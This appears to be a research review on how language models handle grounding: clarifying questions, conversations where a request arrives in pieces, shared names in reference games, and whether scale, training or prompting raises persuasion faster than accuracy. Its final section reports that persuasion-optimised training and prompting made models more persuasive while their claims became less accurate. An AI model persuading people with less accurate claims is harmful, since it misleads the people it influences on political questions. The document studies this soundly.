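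The preference data for Mistral help explain the missing questions. Only 13.8 percent of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4 percent of the rejected ones. This is expected when raters compare single replies. Suppose a user wants a speech for Sam's party, which is 60 percent likely to be for a birthday and 40 percent likely to be for Sam's retirement. The rater sees a finished birthday speech next to a question about what kind of party it is. The speech is relevant and the rater can judge it at once, but the benefit of the question would come in the next reply, which the rater never sees.

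The comparison changes if one counts the whole conversation. Let p be the probability that the model guesses correctly, r the cost to the user of a wrong guess, and c the cost of answering a question. If the answer settles the matter, asking is better when

c < (1 − p) × r

If guesses are wrong 40% of the time and a wrong speech wastes two minutes, guessing wastes 48 seconds on average, while answering the question takes 15 seconds. Someone who rates a single reply sees the time spent asking but not the time it saves.

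### What chat logs show

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, labelled logs of ordinary use from ChatGPT and Bing Chat, and conversations in which a person played the assistant. The chatbots and the human assistants each asked for clarification on 2 percent of their turns. The chatbots' users did so on 6 percent of theirs, so the paper describes the models as three times less likely to clarify than humans. But this compares assistants with users, who have different jobs.

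The frequency of user corrections is more informative. About 18 percent of users' turns with the chatbots corrected a misunderstanding, compared with 3 percent with the human assistants. The chatbots also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for on 45 percent of their turns, compared with 5 percent for the human assistants. Some of this could be due to differences in what people asked for. Still, it fits what practitioners described in 16 interviews for *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues, 2026), where the user usually had to work out what went wrong and supply the missing assumption.

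The researchers also built a benchmark, RIFTS, of 1,740 opening requests from the ChatGPT logs. A separate model predicted from each request alone whether the user would later have to correct or clarify something, ask a follow-up question, or do none of these. To pass, a chatbot had to ask the appropriate kind of question, or none if none was needed. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model o3-mini, averaged 23.2 percent, below the 33 percent expected from random choice. They were right 96.1 percent of the time when no question was needed, but 2.2 percent when one was.

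Some of the labels are debatable. The benchmark labels "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing clarification, although a list of common causes would be a reasonable reply. The scores therefore show that these models hardly ever asked for clarification, but not how often asking would have been better.

### When a request arrives in pieces

Sometimes a model clearly lacks the information it needs. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks only how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting. The answer is five hours, but no model, however capable, could work that out from the first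 message.

Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores averaged 39 percent lower when the models received an instruction in reworded pieces over several messages than when they received it whole. When they received the same pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95.1 percent of their whole-instruction scores, so the rewording caused little of the drop. The models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on their own wrong answers. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were no better at avoiding this.

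Size made little difference to the share of its score a model kept when the problem was split up over a conversation. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters kept 62.5 percent and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion kept 64.2 percent, although the two come from different releases. The larger model still scored much higher in conversation, with 61.5 percent on elementary mathematics compared with 37.4 percent for the smaller one. But the smaller model scored 63.9 percent when it received the whole problem at once, slightly more than the larger model scored in conversation.

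Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Scores often still fell, by amounts that depended on the model and the task, and a model that did better with complete instructions did not necessarily hold up better in conversation. They also replayed conversations with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by "Acknowledged". This raised scores by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. But of 237 conversations that had gone badly, 63.7 percent contained at least one reply whose replacement improved the outcome. A model's own earlier replies therefore worsen the result in some conversations, but account for only part of the overall loss.

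*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested how well models answered questions with the help of retrieved documents. Luna scored highest, but its F1 score dropped 5.4 points when the question was given in pieces. F1 is scored out of 100 and falls when an answer omits correct material or adds wrong material.

### Does a better model need to ask less?

A capable model may ask fewer questions because it guesses better. In the example of Sam's party, if the model could tell from earlier messages that a birthday was 90 percent likely, guessing would lose 0.2 minutes on average, less than the 0.25 minutes it takes to answer a question. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) also argues that a model should ask only when the answer would meaningfully change its decision. Asking few questions is therefore not a fault in itself, and the rate at which human supporters ask may not be right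 for a model.

A question is needless if the model would have acted correctly without asking it, and missing if the model acted wrongly and an answer would have corrected it. To tell which questions are needless or missing, researchers would need to know what the person meant, what the model does without asking, and what it does once it has an answer. They could count both kinds for models of several sizes with the same training. If larger models ask less because they understand more, missing questions should become rarer too.

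Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) come close to testing this in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. In their task, a person describes which of 24 puzzle pieces to place and where, and the AI has to find the right piece without seeing the target pattern. The researchers know which piece the person meant. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5 percent of turns, GPT-5 on 16.7 percent and GPT-5.5 on 6.2 percent. GPT-5.5 still needed to ask, because about a third of the pieces it placed were wrong.

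GPT-5's questions were at least partly well targeted. It asked a question on 22.3 percent of the turns where GPT-4.1 had originally placed the wrong piece, and on 11.1 percent of those where GPT-4.1 had been right. When the researchers described the pieces in words instead of showing them, the difference was no longer significant. GPT-4.1's mistakes are also an imperfect guide to when GPT-5 needed help.

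Models don't ask for clarification, perhaps partly because they fail to detect the ambiguity. When asked how likely each piece was to be the intended one, they reported more uncertainty as instructions became vaguer. Adding similar-looking pieces raised their error rate from 19 to 50 percent but hardly increased the uncertainty they reported. They often chose a similar but wrong piece almost as confidently as the right one.

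People cannot easily make up for this. In an experiment with 210 participants, those who saw only the AI's usual messages accepted 78 percent of its wrong placements and 79 percent of its right ones. When the messages described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt on about half of the wrong turns, people accepted 36 percent of the wrong placements and 74 percent of the right ones. But the researchers had used the correct answers to decide where to express doubt. When they used the model's own reported uncertainty instead, people accepted 50 percent of the wrong placements and 60 percent of the right ones.

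### What the partners agreed

Personal agents, which remember a user between sessions, also have to keep track of what they have settled with that user. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that proposes to decline all future sales pitches. In one version the user agrees, and in another the user moves on without answering. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first case and ask the user in the second.

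An agent received credit only if it acted correctly in both histories. Across four models and several memory systems, the best score was 23 percent. With access to the full conversation, the top score was 14 percent. Fuller records of what the assistant had proposed often worsened results. With one memory system, they raised the share of ignored proposals that Qwen3.8-Flash carried out from 26 percent to 53 percent.

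The researchers also tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When these agents kept an ignored proposal in memory, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86 to 100 percent of the time. By Clark and Brennan's standard, a proposal that the user never took up is not common ground. Real conversations are less clear-cut, since people often accept a proposal by carrying on as if it were settled.

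Telling the models which proposals the user had accepted helped a great deal. DeepSeek-Flash, with reasoning switched on, rose from 7 to 73 percent. It could evidently use this information but seldom inferred it from the conversation. All four models were small, inexpensive versions, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of scale.

Partners can also say they agree but mean different things. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a technical lead who tells an engineer to learn Torch, and the engineer agrees. The lead means an old system written in the language Lua, while the engineer studies its modern successor, PyTorch. To find such cases, a model reads a transcript and writes multiple-choice questions for the participants, whose differing answers reveal the disagreement.

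GPT-5.4 scored highest among the models not trained for this task, with an F1 of 49.5 on dialogues between simulated participants. Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters scored 38.1 and the older Qwen3 with 8 billion scored 28.0, so size may help. But after training on the task, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 51.8. In 18 real meetings, it found an average of 2.89 disagreements that the participants confirmed they had not voiced.

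When the researchers gave the untrained 8-billion-parameter model the participants' private goals and assumptions, its score rose to about 76. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from information missing from the transcript, which someone has to ask for. However, these models were examining other people's conversations, and they might be worse at noticing a misunderstanding in their own.

### Training models to ask

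Sterken and Kirkpatrick, in *Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context*, suggest that the architecture of current models may fundamentally limit how well they handle common ground. That may be true of long conversations, but even small models seem capable of asking more and better questions.

Telling a model to ask questions is not enough to make it ask them when people would. When Shaikh and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 this instruction, it asked follow-up questions in 42.3 percent of its emotional-support messages, far more than people did. Its agreement with people about when to ask follow-up questions improved but remained low, and its agreement about when to request clarification was no better than chance.

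Changing what training rewards works better. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes an earlier method that simulates the rest of the conversation and scores each possible question by the accuracy of the final answer. The method then applies direct preference optimization, the same technique that made Mistral ask fewer follow-up questions. The technique is evidently not the problem, as long as the preferences reflect later turns.

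*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning with two rewards, one for questions that yield useful information and another for asking when a request is ambiguous. Models trained with only the first reward asked useful questions but infrequently, while those trained with only the second asked more often but less productively, so the training needed both. The models had 3 to 9 billion parameters, and whether the method works on much larger ones is unknown.

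*Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on tasks that a user reveals gradually, partly by teaching it to put off answering until it had enough information. The model's accuracy rose from 44.7 to 71.7 percent. Laban and colleagues had found that a Llama model almost nine times larger lost nearly as large a share of its score on such tasks as the 8B model did. This is good evidence that training can repair a weakness that greater size leaves largely in place, although the users were simulated and real ones may be less cooperative.

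Questions also affect the person who answers them. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation within a week. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, for example whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Some of the assistant's recommendations followed these preferences but broke a stated requirement.

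People who had answered clarifying questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to miss a fault when it concerned the part of the decision they had been asked about. Clarifying questions can therefore bring an answer closer to what the user wants while also making its mistakes more convincing.

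## Do models and people come to share names for things?

People who keep talking about the same things can agree on names for them. Two colleagues might first mention "the spreadsheet where the dates come out wrong" and, a week later, call it "the date sheet". Psychologists call this kind of temporary agreement a conceptual pact, and it need not work for anyone else. Pacts are a good test of communicative grounding because they exist only if both partners accept them. In tests so far, language models have rarely formed pacts with people, even when they did well at the naming games used in the tests. However, a fairly small model can learn to use short shared names if its training rewards them.

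### A game about shapes without names

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, seated eight pairs of students with a screen between partners and gave each student the same 12 tangrams, black figures made from seven simple shapes. Many tangrams look vaguely like people, but they have no standard names. One student, the director, had the figures in a target order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put theirs in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time.

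Directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 on the sixth. One director began by describing a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front. On the second trial, the director called it "the person ice skating that has two arms", and from the fourth trial on, "the ice skater". Matchers also contributed, asking for more description on 36 percent of the figures on the first trial. By the last trial, directors described most figures in a single turn.

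By the sixth trial, each figure had a name that the director used whichever other figures were left to place, rather than a description with just enough detail to tell it apart from them. In the first trial, descriptions got shorter by 4.6 words with each position as the choice narrowed. The choice narrowed just as much in the sixth trial, but descriptions got shorter by only 0.4 words per position.

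In later experiments, descriptions became shorter and wording more stable, and accuracy also rose. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs could hardly have found a rise in accuracy, because their pairs misplaced only 2 percent of the figures.

*From partners to populations* (2021) explains the shortening with a model of a speaker who weighs how informative a description is against the effort of producing it. In a simplified version, a description's score is its chance of success minus 0.05 for each word. Suppose a six-word description has a 0.9 chance of success and a two-word one has a 0.6 chance. The long one scores 0.9 − 0.30 = 0.60 and the short one 0.6 − 0.10 = 0.50, so the speaker chooses the long one. After a few successes, the listener connects each part of the description with the figure, and both versions have a 0.95 chance. The long one now scores 0.65 and the short one 0.85, so the speaker chooses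 the short one. Without the deduction for each word, the speaker would never have a reason to shorten the description.

The resulting names are specific to the pair. *Private Etymology* (2026) recounts that listeners can associate an expression with the partner who used it, and may have difficulty when that partner unexpectedly uses a different expression for the same thing.

### Measuring shared wording

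Lexical overlap measures how far a new description reuses the words of the previous one. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, define it as

overlap = (content words that appear in both descriptions) / (content words in the new description)

Content words are words such as nouns and verbs, as opposed to "the" or "with". In the ice skater example, the director said "the person ice skating, with two arms" on the third trial, which has the content words "person", "ice", "skating", "two" and "arms". On the fourth trial the director said "the ice skater", which has the content words "ice" and "skater". Only "ice", one of those two words, had appeared on the third trial, so the overlap was 0.5. On the fifth trial the director said "the ice skater" again, so the overlap was 1.

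The score of 0.5 is too low, since "skating" and "skater" express the same idea. Scores can also be too high. A director who repeats the same 40-word description every time scores 1 without having agreed on a name with anyone, so overlap means little unless one also considers the length of the descriptions.

### Twelve baskets

Zeng and colleagues replaced the tangrams with photographs of 12 baskets and let the partners type messages freely. The matcher also saw extra baskets, so that the last matches would not be trivially easy. The same person or model directed in all four rounds. The 89 pairs covered every combination of people and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which ran with reasoning switched off so that it would reply quickly. Participants knew that their partner might be an AI but not whether it was.

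The 32 human pairs placed about 80 percent of the baskets correctly in the first round and over 90 percent in the last, and they used fewer words and turns as they went. One pair settled on "scary rodent" for a basket, a name the matcher had helped create. Another pair called a basket "the one we worked hard on last time", which wouldn't help an outsider identify it.

The 18 pairs of GPT-5.2 copies started better, at 92 percent, but fell to 77 percent. They used about 1,355 words in the first round, roughly three times as many as the human pairs, and about 1,384 in the last. Their overlap stayed around 0.6, slightly higher than people's, because the director kept producing similar long descriptions. The matcher often repeated the whole description back when a person would have typed "got it". In later rounds the director also sometimes described baskets in the wrong order, which lowers the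 score even when the descriptions are good.

Mixed pairs did worse. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy began at 85 percent and dropped by about 15 percentage points per round. The model kept using new words in its descriptions, and some people who asked for clarification appeared to give up. When a person directed GPT-5.2, accuracy started the lowest of all and did not improve. In one of these games, the director adopted the model's phrase "little feet" for a basket, but the model kept adding other details from earlier rounds, including the basket's red eyes.

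### Ten tangrams

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) used ten tangrams and OpenAI's GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting. On each turn, the director sent one description, the matcher chose a figure without replying, and both then saw the figure the director had meant and the one the matcher had chosen. The partners then swapped roles. Each figure came up once in each of five blocks.

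| Pair | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy, last block | Words, first block | Words, last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | between the other two | about 30 |

The model pairs therefore learned to understand each other better than the people did, but hardly shortened their messages. By the end, they also had about twice the human pairs' lexical overlap. Part of that lead comes from the measure, which favors pairs that never shorten their descriptions. Jones and colleagues divided the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both descriptions, so dropping a word lowers the score. If "the person ice skating, with two arms" becomes "the person ice skating", Zeng and colleagues' formula gives 3/3 for the content words, while Jones and colleagues' formula gives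 3/5.

People and models also described the figures differently. In human pairs, 68 percent of the descriptions were analogies, such as "the ice skater", and 12 percent were geometric. In model pairs, only 5 percent were pure analogies, and nearly all the rest listed triangles, angles and positions or mixed such details with an analogy. In every combination of director and matcher except GPT-5 directing a person, directors kept more of a description's wording if it had worked last time.

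In a second experiment, GPT-5 was told to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Its messages to people became as short as people's own, it used analogies far more often, and it kept more of the wording that had worked. Accuracy in mixed pairs rose a little, but both accuracy and overlap stayed well below those of human pairs. Yet 59 percent of GPT-5's partners thought it was human, compared with 12 percent under the original instructions.

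### Overlap without a shared history

Two copies of GPT-5 might use the same words because they agreed on them, or because they would have chosen those words anyway. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, tried to separate these explanations. They had 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies play a tangram game from an existing collection of 42 recorded human games. They then built artificial pairs by combining rounds from two different real pairs, matched by target and approximate stage of the game. Both players in an artificial pair had talked about the target before, but never with each other. If shared wording depends on shared history, it should largely disappear in the artificial pairs.

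About one in five turns in the real human pairs contained an expression that the partners shared. The odds of this were 6.85 times higher than in artificial pairs, whose members had never played together. Copies of GPT-5 shared expressions about equally often whether or not they had played together, in 97.9 percent of turns in real pairs and 98.2 percent in artificial ones.

This comparison can't rule out pacts between the models. The models' turns averaged 59 tokens, against 7 for people, and one shared expression was enough for a turn to count, so the score was almost bound to be near 100 percent in both conditions. The comparison does show that high overlap between copies of one model is not evidence of a pact.

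Message length is more informative. Between the first and second mention of a piece, people cut their descriptions from 29.0 words to 15.3, while GPT-5's went from 71.7 to 69.1. The models had few chances to shorten their descriptions further, since each piece came up only 1.72 times on average. Each piece carried a two-letter tag so that a model could report its choice. A session ended as soon as a model revealed a tag to its partner, and all 45 sessions ended that way.

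### Why the basket and tangram results differ

The accuracy of model pairs fell in one experiment and rose almost to 100 percent in the other. The designs differ in several ways at once:

| | Zeng and colleagues | Jones and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.2, reasoning off | GPT-5, low reasoning effort |
| Roles | the same throughout | swapped every turn |
| Feedback | after each round of 12 baskets | after every description |
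| Messages | free conversation | one description, no reply |
| Accuracy of model pairs | 92% to 77% | 56% to 99% |

Feedback after every description probably explains much of the result. Once both copies have been told which figure a description meant, the matcher can search the conversation for similar wording and choose the same figure again, with little need to look at the shapes. This would explain why accuracy rose from 56 to 86 percent after one block. It would also explain why the descriptions stayed long, since a model can easily match a long text with an earlier one. Feedback only at the end of a round makes it harder to tell which descriptions worked.

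Swapping roles could also help, because each copy would then have to describe figures its partner has already described. But people don't need to swap, since Zeng and colleagues' human pairs formed pacts in fixed roles.

Much of the decline with the baskets may be due to the models running without reasoning. When Zeng and colleagues switched reasoning on for pairs of GPT-5.2 copies, accuracy moved between 83 and 100 percent without falling steadily. At the highest setting, the director's descriptions of the baskets shrank from 663 content words in the first round to 327 in the last, when the pair placed every basket correctly. That looks like the beginning of the human pattern, though the whole conversation shrank only from 1,981 words to 1,809. Each setting also had only one or two games, and a single basket accounts for 8.3 percentage points of accuracy.

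The instructions may have made GPT-5.2 less likely to reuse names, if it took them literally. The prompt described feedback from the previous round as showing "DIFFERENT baskets", but the same 12 baskets came back in a new order.

In Wang and colleagues' games, GPT-5 became more likely to fail as a session went on, even with alternating roles, feedback after each guess and a high reasoning setting. The board had 20 pieces and each seldom came up again, so the models had more to keep track of and less to gain from earlier rounds. To find out which difference matters, researchers would have to change one at a time, for example by repeating the basket game with feedback after every basket.

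The experiments gave consistent results on the points that matter most to users. By default, models did not arrive at short names with each other, and they did badly with people.

### Better players, same long descriptions

Zeng and colleagues began with GPT-4o, but four rounds of 12 baskets were too complex for it, while GPT-5.2 could play. Wang and colleagues also found some models unsuitable when choosing one. Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision read only 19 percent of the tags correctly. GPT-4o read 90 percent but often gave the tag away in difficult rounds. In trial games, GPT-5 identified 94 percent of the targets without giving away any tags.

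Newer models were thus much better at seeing the pictures, following the rules and finding the target, but they still did not settle on a shared name by the second or third mention of a thing, as people do. Zeng and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2025 experiment, in which pairs of models came close to human accuracy in a photograph-matching game but adapted their wording less and communicated less efficiently than people. Players can evidently succeed in these games without such pacts, because a sufficiently detailed description is usually enough.

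GPT-5.2 differs from GPT-4o in more than size, so comparing them can't show what scale alone contributes. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) offers a slightly better comparison, testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o alongside open models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. None of the four became more efficient during the game, and they often lengthened their messages. If size produced this ability, the two commercial models, which are presumably much larger, should have shown some sign of it.

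### Training for short names

Hua and colleagues then trained the two open models on dialogue from 2,000 television scripts. A character might mention "the blue pickup my brother left me" and later "the pickup". The training data marked the short version as the better way to mention the truck again. For first mentions, other examples marked the long version as better, so that the models would not say "the pickup" to someone who had never heard of it. The models also learned to write a special marker before mentioning something again.

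In a different task, the models had to describe everyday objects, such as a dustpan, without naming them. Each object came up six times, and another model had to guess it. The trained version of Google's Gemma shortened its messages by 26 percent, from 42 characters to 31, and the trained Llama by 14 percent. Accuracy improved at the same time, and scores on a general test barely changed.

People still did better, ending with descriptions of about 17 characters. But this figure leaves out the 35.5 percent of human players who kept changing their descriptions, apparently because some thought the instructions required it. These players were wordier and less accurate than the rest, so the human pattern is a strong tendency but not universal.

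In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma without examples of people shortening their descriptions. The model played simulated games in which it described one of four pictures to a listener model. It wrote four descriptions of each picture, and the training favoured the shortest one that led the listener to the right picture. Suppose it wrote "a man flying a red kite on the beach", "man with red kite", "red kite" and "kite", and the listener picked the wrong picture only for "kite". Training would then favour "red kite" over the other three, because two are longer and one failed.

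The trained model then played with people. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41 percent shorter and success rose by about 15 percent. With tangrams, the messages became 29 percent shorter and success rose by 27 percent. By the last repetition of a picture, people also responded faster to this model than to versions without the training.

Training had to reward both success and brevity. A model trained only for success was more accurate, but its messages grew 7 percent longer over a game. When training rewarded only brevity, a listener model's accuracy in the photograph game fell almost to chance. The simplified calculation predicts both results, since a speaker never shortens its messages if there is no penalty per word and says too little if the penalty is all that counts.

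A 12-billion-parameter model can therefore learn, with modest training, to do something that GPT-5.2 did not do by default. As with clarifying questions, changing which behavior training rewarded helped more than using a more capable model. However, the setting was narrow. It had only four pictures, and the model always did the describing, so it never had to adopt a name that a person had proposed. GPT-5.2 did badly at this when the object was the basket with little feet.

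### Ability, incentive or a different way of seeing?

Models could fail to agree on names with their partners because they can't, because nothing encourages them to, or because they see the figures differently.

Models can probably learn to use short, shared names. When told to be brief and use analogies, pairs of GPT-5 copies became as concise as people while keeping high accuracy and overlap. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and they had adjusted the instructions based on watching such pairs play, so the result shows what the model can do rather than what it tends to do. Earlier research also found that models can follow a partner's increasingly short descriptions about as well as people can, even though they do not shorten their own.

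Models do seem to have a narrower difficulty keeping track of what the pair has settled. GPT-5.2 lost its place in the order of the baskets and sometimes described the wrong one. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) proposes that the matcher keep separate records of the names the partners have agreed on, those they are still negotiating and those they have ruled out. This could prevent some lapses, but a record of agreed names is useful only if the partners agree on some.

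Incentives explain well why the models' messages are long. Extra sentences take effort for people but not for models, and training on human preferences tends to lengthen answers. Rewarding brevity or asking for it makes messages shorter. But Jones and colleagues' second experiment shows that length is not the only problem, because mixed pairs remained much less accurate even when the model's messages were as short as a person's.

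That leaves the possibility that people and models associate the figures with different things. "Leaping dancer" is a good name only if the partner also associates the figure with a dancer. Two copies of GPT-5 will tend to make the same association because they have the same parameters, but a person may see a bird or nothing in particular. A geometric description avoids this risk but is long and hard to follow. If this is the explanation, asking GPT-5 for analogies changes its style without ensuring that people share the analogies it picks.

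When Zeng and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell to 50 percent by the fourth round, whichever model directed. Pairs of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also did much worse than two copies of GPT-5.2. So models from different companies may have trouble with each other's descriptions too, although each combination played at most two games.

The training experiment also fits, given how Gemma was prepared for it. People and models already share familiar names for ordinary scenes in photographs, but not for tangrams, and at first Gemma could not even describe different tangrams distinctly. Vaduguru and colleagues therefore trained the part of the model that processes images on tangram descriptions written by people. This may have taught the model to see the figures more as people do before it received any reward for brevity, and the reward could then have taught it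 to shorten its descriptions.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. People's behaviour is also part of the cause, since they sent longer messages to GPT-5 than to each other. A direct test would ask people and a model to name each figure separately before they play. If the main obstacle is that they see the figures differently, pairs of a person and a model should quickly agree on short names for the figures they already see alike and keep failing on the others. If they failed equally on both, the main obstacle would be how the model handles the conversation.

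None of the tests found so far includes a model newer than GPT-5.2. GPT-6 Astra's shorthand for unfamiliar puzzle games suggests that newer models can invent short names when useful, but it wrote that shorthand in private notes that no one else had to understand.

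## Does scale add persuasion faster than accuracy?

In the comparison that best isolated model size, persuasion and accuracy both grew with scale. If *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* is right that fluency outgrows meaning, accuracy should lag persuasion as models get larger. Accuracy fell as persuasion rose mostly where someone had trained or prompted a model to persuade, and such training or prompting worked on a small model as well as on large ones.

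### How researchers measure persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, adults in the UK first rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100. Most then talked with a model that had instructions to argue for one side, for at least two turns and at most ten, and rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the groups afterwards:

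effect = average final rating with the conversation − average final rating without it

If people who talked with the model end at 61 and the control group ends at 52, the effect is 9 percentage points. Comparing people's final ratings only with their own earlier ones would be less reliable, because ratings can drift when someone answers the same question twice.

The study appeared in *Science* in December 2025 and covered 19 models and 707 issues. Its reported total of 76,977 participants across three experiments represents 42,357 different people, many of whom took part in more than one experiment. Their conversations with the models contained 466,769 checkable claims.

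Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people by about 9 points. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. People might not argue about politics with a chatbot for nine minutes outside a paid survey, so the differences between models are more informative than the absolute size of the effects.

### What more computation adds

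Among the Qwen and Llama models that received identical chat training, each tenfold increase in training computation added 1.83 points of persuasion, with a 95 percent interval from 1.42 to 2.25. The largest model used about 5,000 times as much computation as the smallest, or 3.7 tenfold increases, so the trend implies that it was almost 7 points more persuasive.

Among models with their developers' own post-training, a tenfold increase in computation added only 0.32 points, with an interval of −1.18 to 1.85, so there may have been no gain at all. Grok-3 used roughly 12 times as much computation as GPT-4o, by outside estimates, but moved people by 9.05 points, compared with 11.76 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. An August 2024 version, thought to be the same size, moved people by 8.62 points.

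In a direct comparison of two versions of GPT-4o, the newer one scored 3.50 points higher. Based on the researchers' trend for all models, a hundredfold increase in computation beyond the frontier would add 3.19 points. OpenAI's changes to one model's post-training therefore made about as much difference as a hundredfold increase in scale would.

Some of the same researchers had earlier tested single written messages in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). They had 24 models write 720 messages of 150 to 250 words on ten US policy issues. The 25,982 US adults in the experiment each read one of these messages, a message written by a person, or no message. A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.77 points. Each tenfold increase in parameter count added about 2.9 points (1.26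 points per unit of the natural logarithm).

A straight line on a logarithmic scale means diminishing returns. Going from 100 billion to 1 trillion parameters adds as much persuasiveness as going from 1 to 10 billion, but requires adding a hundred times as many parameters. The curve that fitted best flattened even sooner. It predicts that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, while the straight line predicts 2.9. The researchers had not planned this comparison of curves, and the best one fitted only somewhat better, so the exact ceiling is uncertain. But they also found that Qwen1.5 with 7 billion parameters was about as persuasive as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the strongest models they tested.

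Larger models may have been more persuasive mainly because their messages made sense. The smallest model in the experiment had only 70 million parameters, and a text that wanders off the subject is unlikely to persuade a reader. Hackenburg and colleagues scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on the assigned issue and argued for the assigned side. When they adjusted for this score, the effect of model size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. The strongest models already had the highest possible score, so making them larger could not improve it.

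This finding partly supports the view that scale improves form. Legible spelling and grammar are part of fluency, but arguing for the assigned side of the assigned issue takes more than fluency, even if none of the claims have to be true. The adjustment is also only suggestive, because the researchers did not vary coherence independently of the other differences between large and small models.

In the conversation study, a straight line fit the effect of computation as well as a curve did, so there was no clear sign of a ceiling. A model has more to do in a conversation than in a short message, since it has to answer objections as they come up.

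### Training and prompting for persuasion

Much of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* is about ways to make a given model more persuasive. The researchers tried two kinds of post-training on the 8-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

The researchers first fine-tuned the models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, which made no significant difference to persuasion. They then trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points to an average of 7.3, and made the 8-billion-parameter Llama at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63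 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike, so choosing among them made less difference.

The researchers also varied the instructions they gave the models. Telling a model to supply plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Other instructions were to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's views before arguing. The last two did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. Giving the model personal information about its listener added 0.43 points on average, much less than common fears of individually targeted propaganda would suggest.

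In the study, post-training increased persuasion by up to 51 percent and prompting by up to 27 percent. By comparison, the trend across all models shows that a tenfold increase in computation adds 1.59 points. That is 15 percent of the average effect for frontier models, which was 10.6 points, so a hundredfold increase would add about 30 percent.

Post-training and prompting can increase persuasion more than a single tenfold increase in scale does. But among the identically tuned models, the largest is almost 7 points more persuasive than the smallest, a bigger gain than any single method gives. Scale explains much of how models became persuasive. For someone who already has a capable model, a better prompt or a reward model takes far less computation than a tenfold increase in scale.

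### More claims, fewer of them true

The instruction to use facts worked mainly by getting models to make more checkable claims. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasion across all conditions in the study, and 75 percent among models with their developers' own post-training.

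To check the claims, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o that could search the web and rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81 percent of claims scored above 50, the study's threshold for calling a claim accurate. The accuracy of the claims moved with persuasion in some comparisons and against it in others:

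| Change | Persuasion, in points | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computation, same chat training | +1.83 | higher in larger models |
| Reward model added to Llama 3.1 | +2.32 | −2.22 points |
| Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on persuasive conversations | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 points |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | +3.50 | −12.53 points |
| Instruction to use facts | +2.29 | −16 points for the newer GPT-4o |

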